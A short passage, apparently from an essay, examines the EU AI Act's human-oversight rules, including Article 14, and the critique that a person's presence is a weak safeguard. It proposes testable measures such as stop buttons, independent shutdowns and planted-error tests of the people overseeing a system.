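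Article 14 has a similar weakness. It requires suppliers to enable people to notice anomalies and resist over-reliance, but people may still fail to do so, as the experiment with doctors and biased models showed.

The rules still have some value. If they require a stop button, the machine must have one that an inspector can check, and a duty to provide information gives an engineer grounds to demand it from her supplier. Green's objection applies most strongly to rules that treat a person's presence as the safeguard, and much less to rules that require a heartbeat signal, a load sensor or a shutdown that works without the computer, because an inspector can test each of these.

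Inspectors could also test the person responsible for a working system by planting errors in it and recording how many she catches in the time available. They could then compare her refusals with what mechanics found inside the gearbox. The AI Act already requires suppliers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are, but it does not require anyone to measure how often the person overseeing a system notices when it is wrong.
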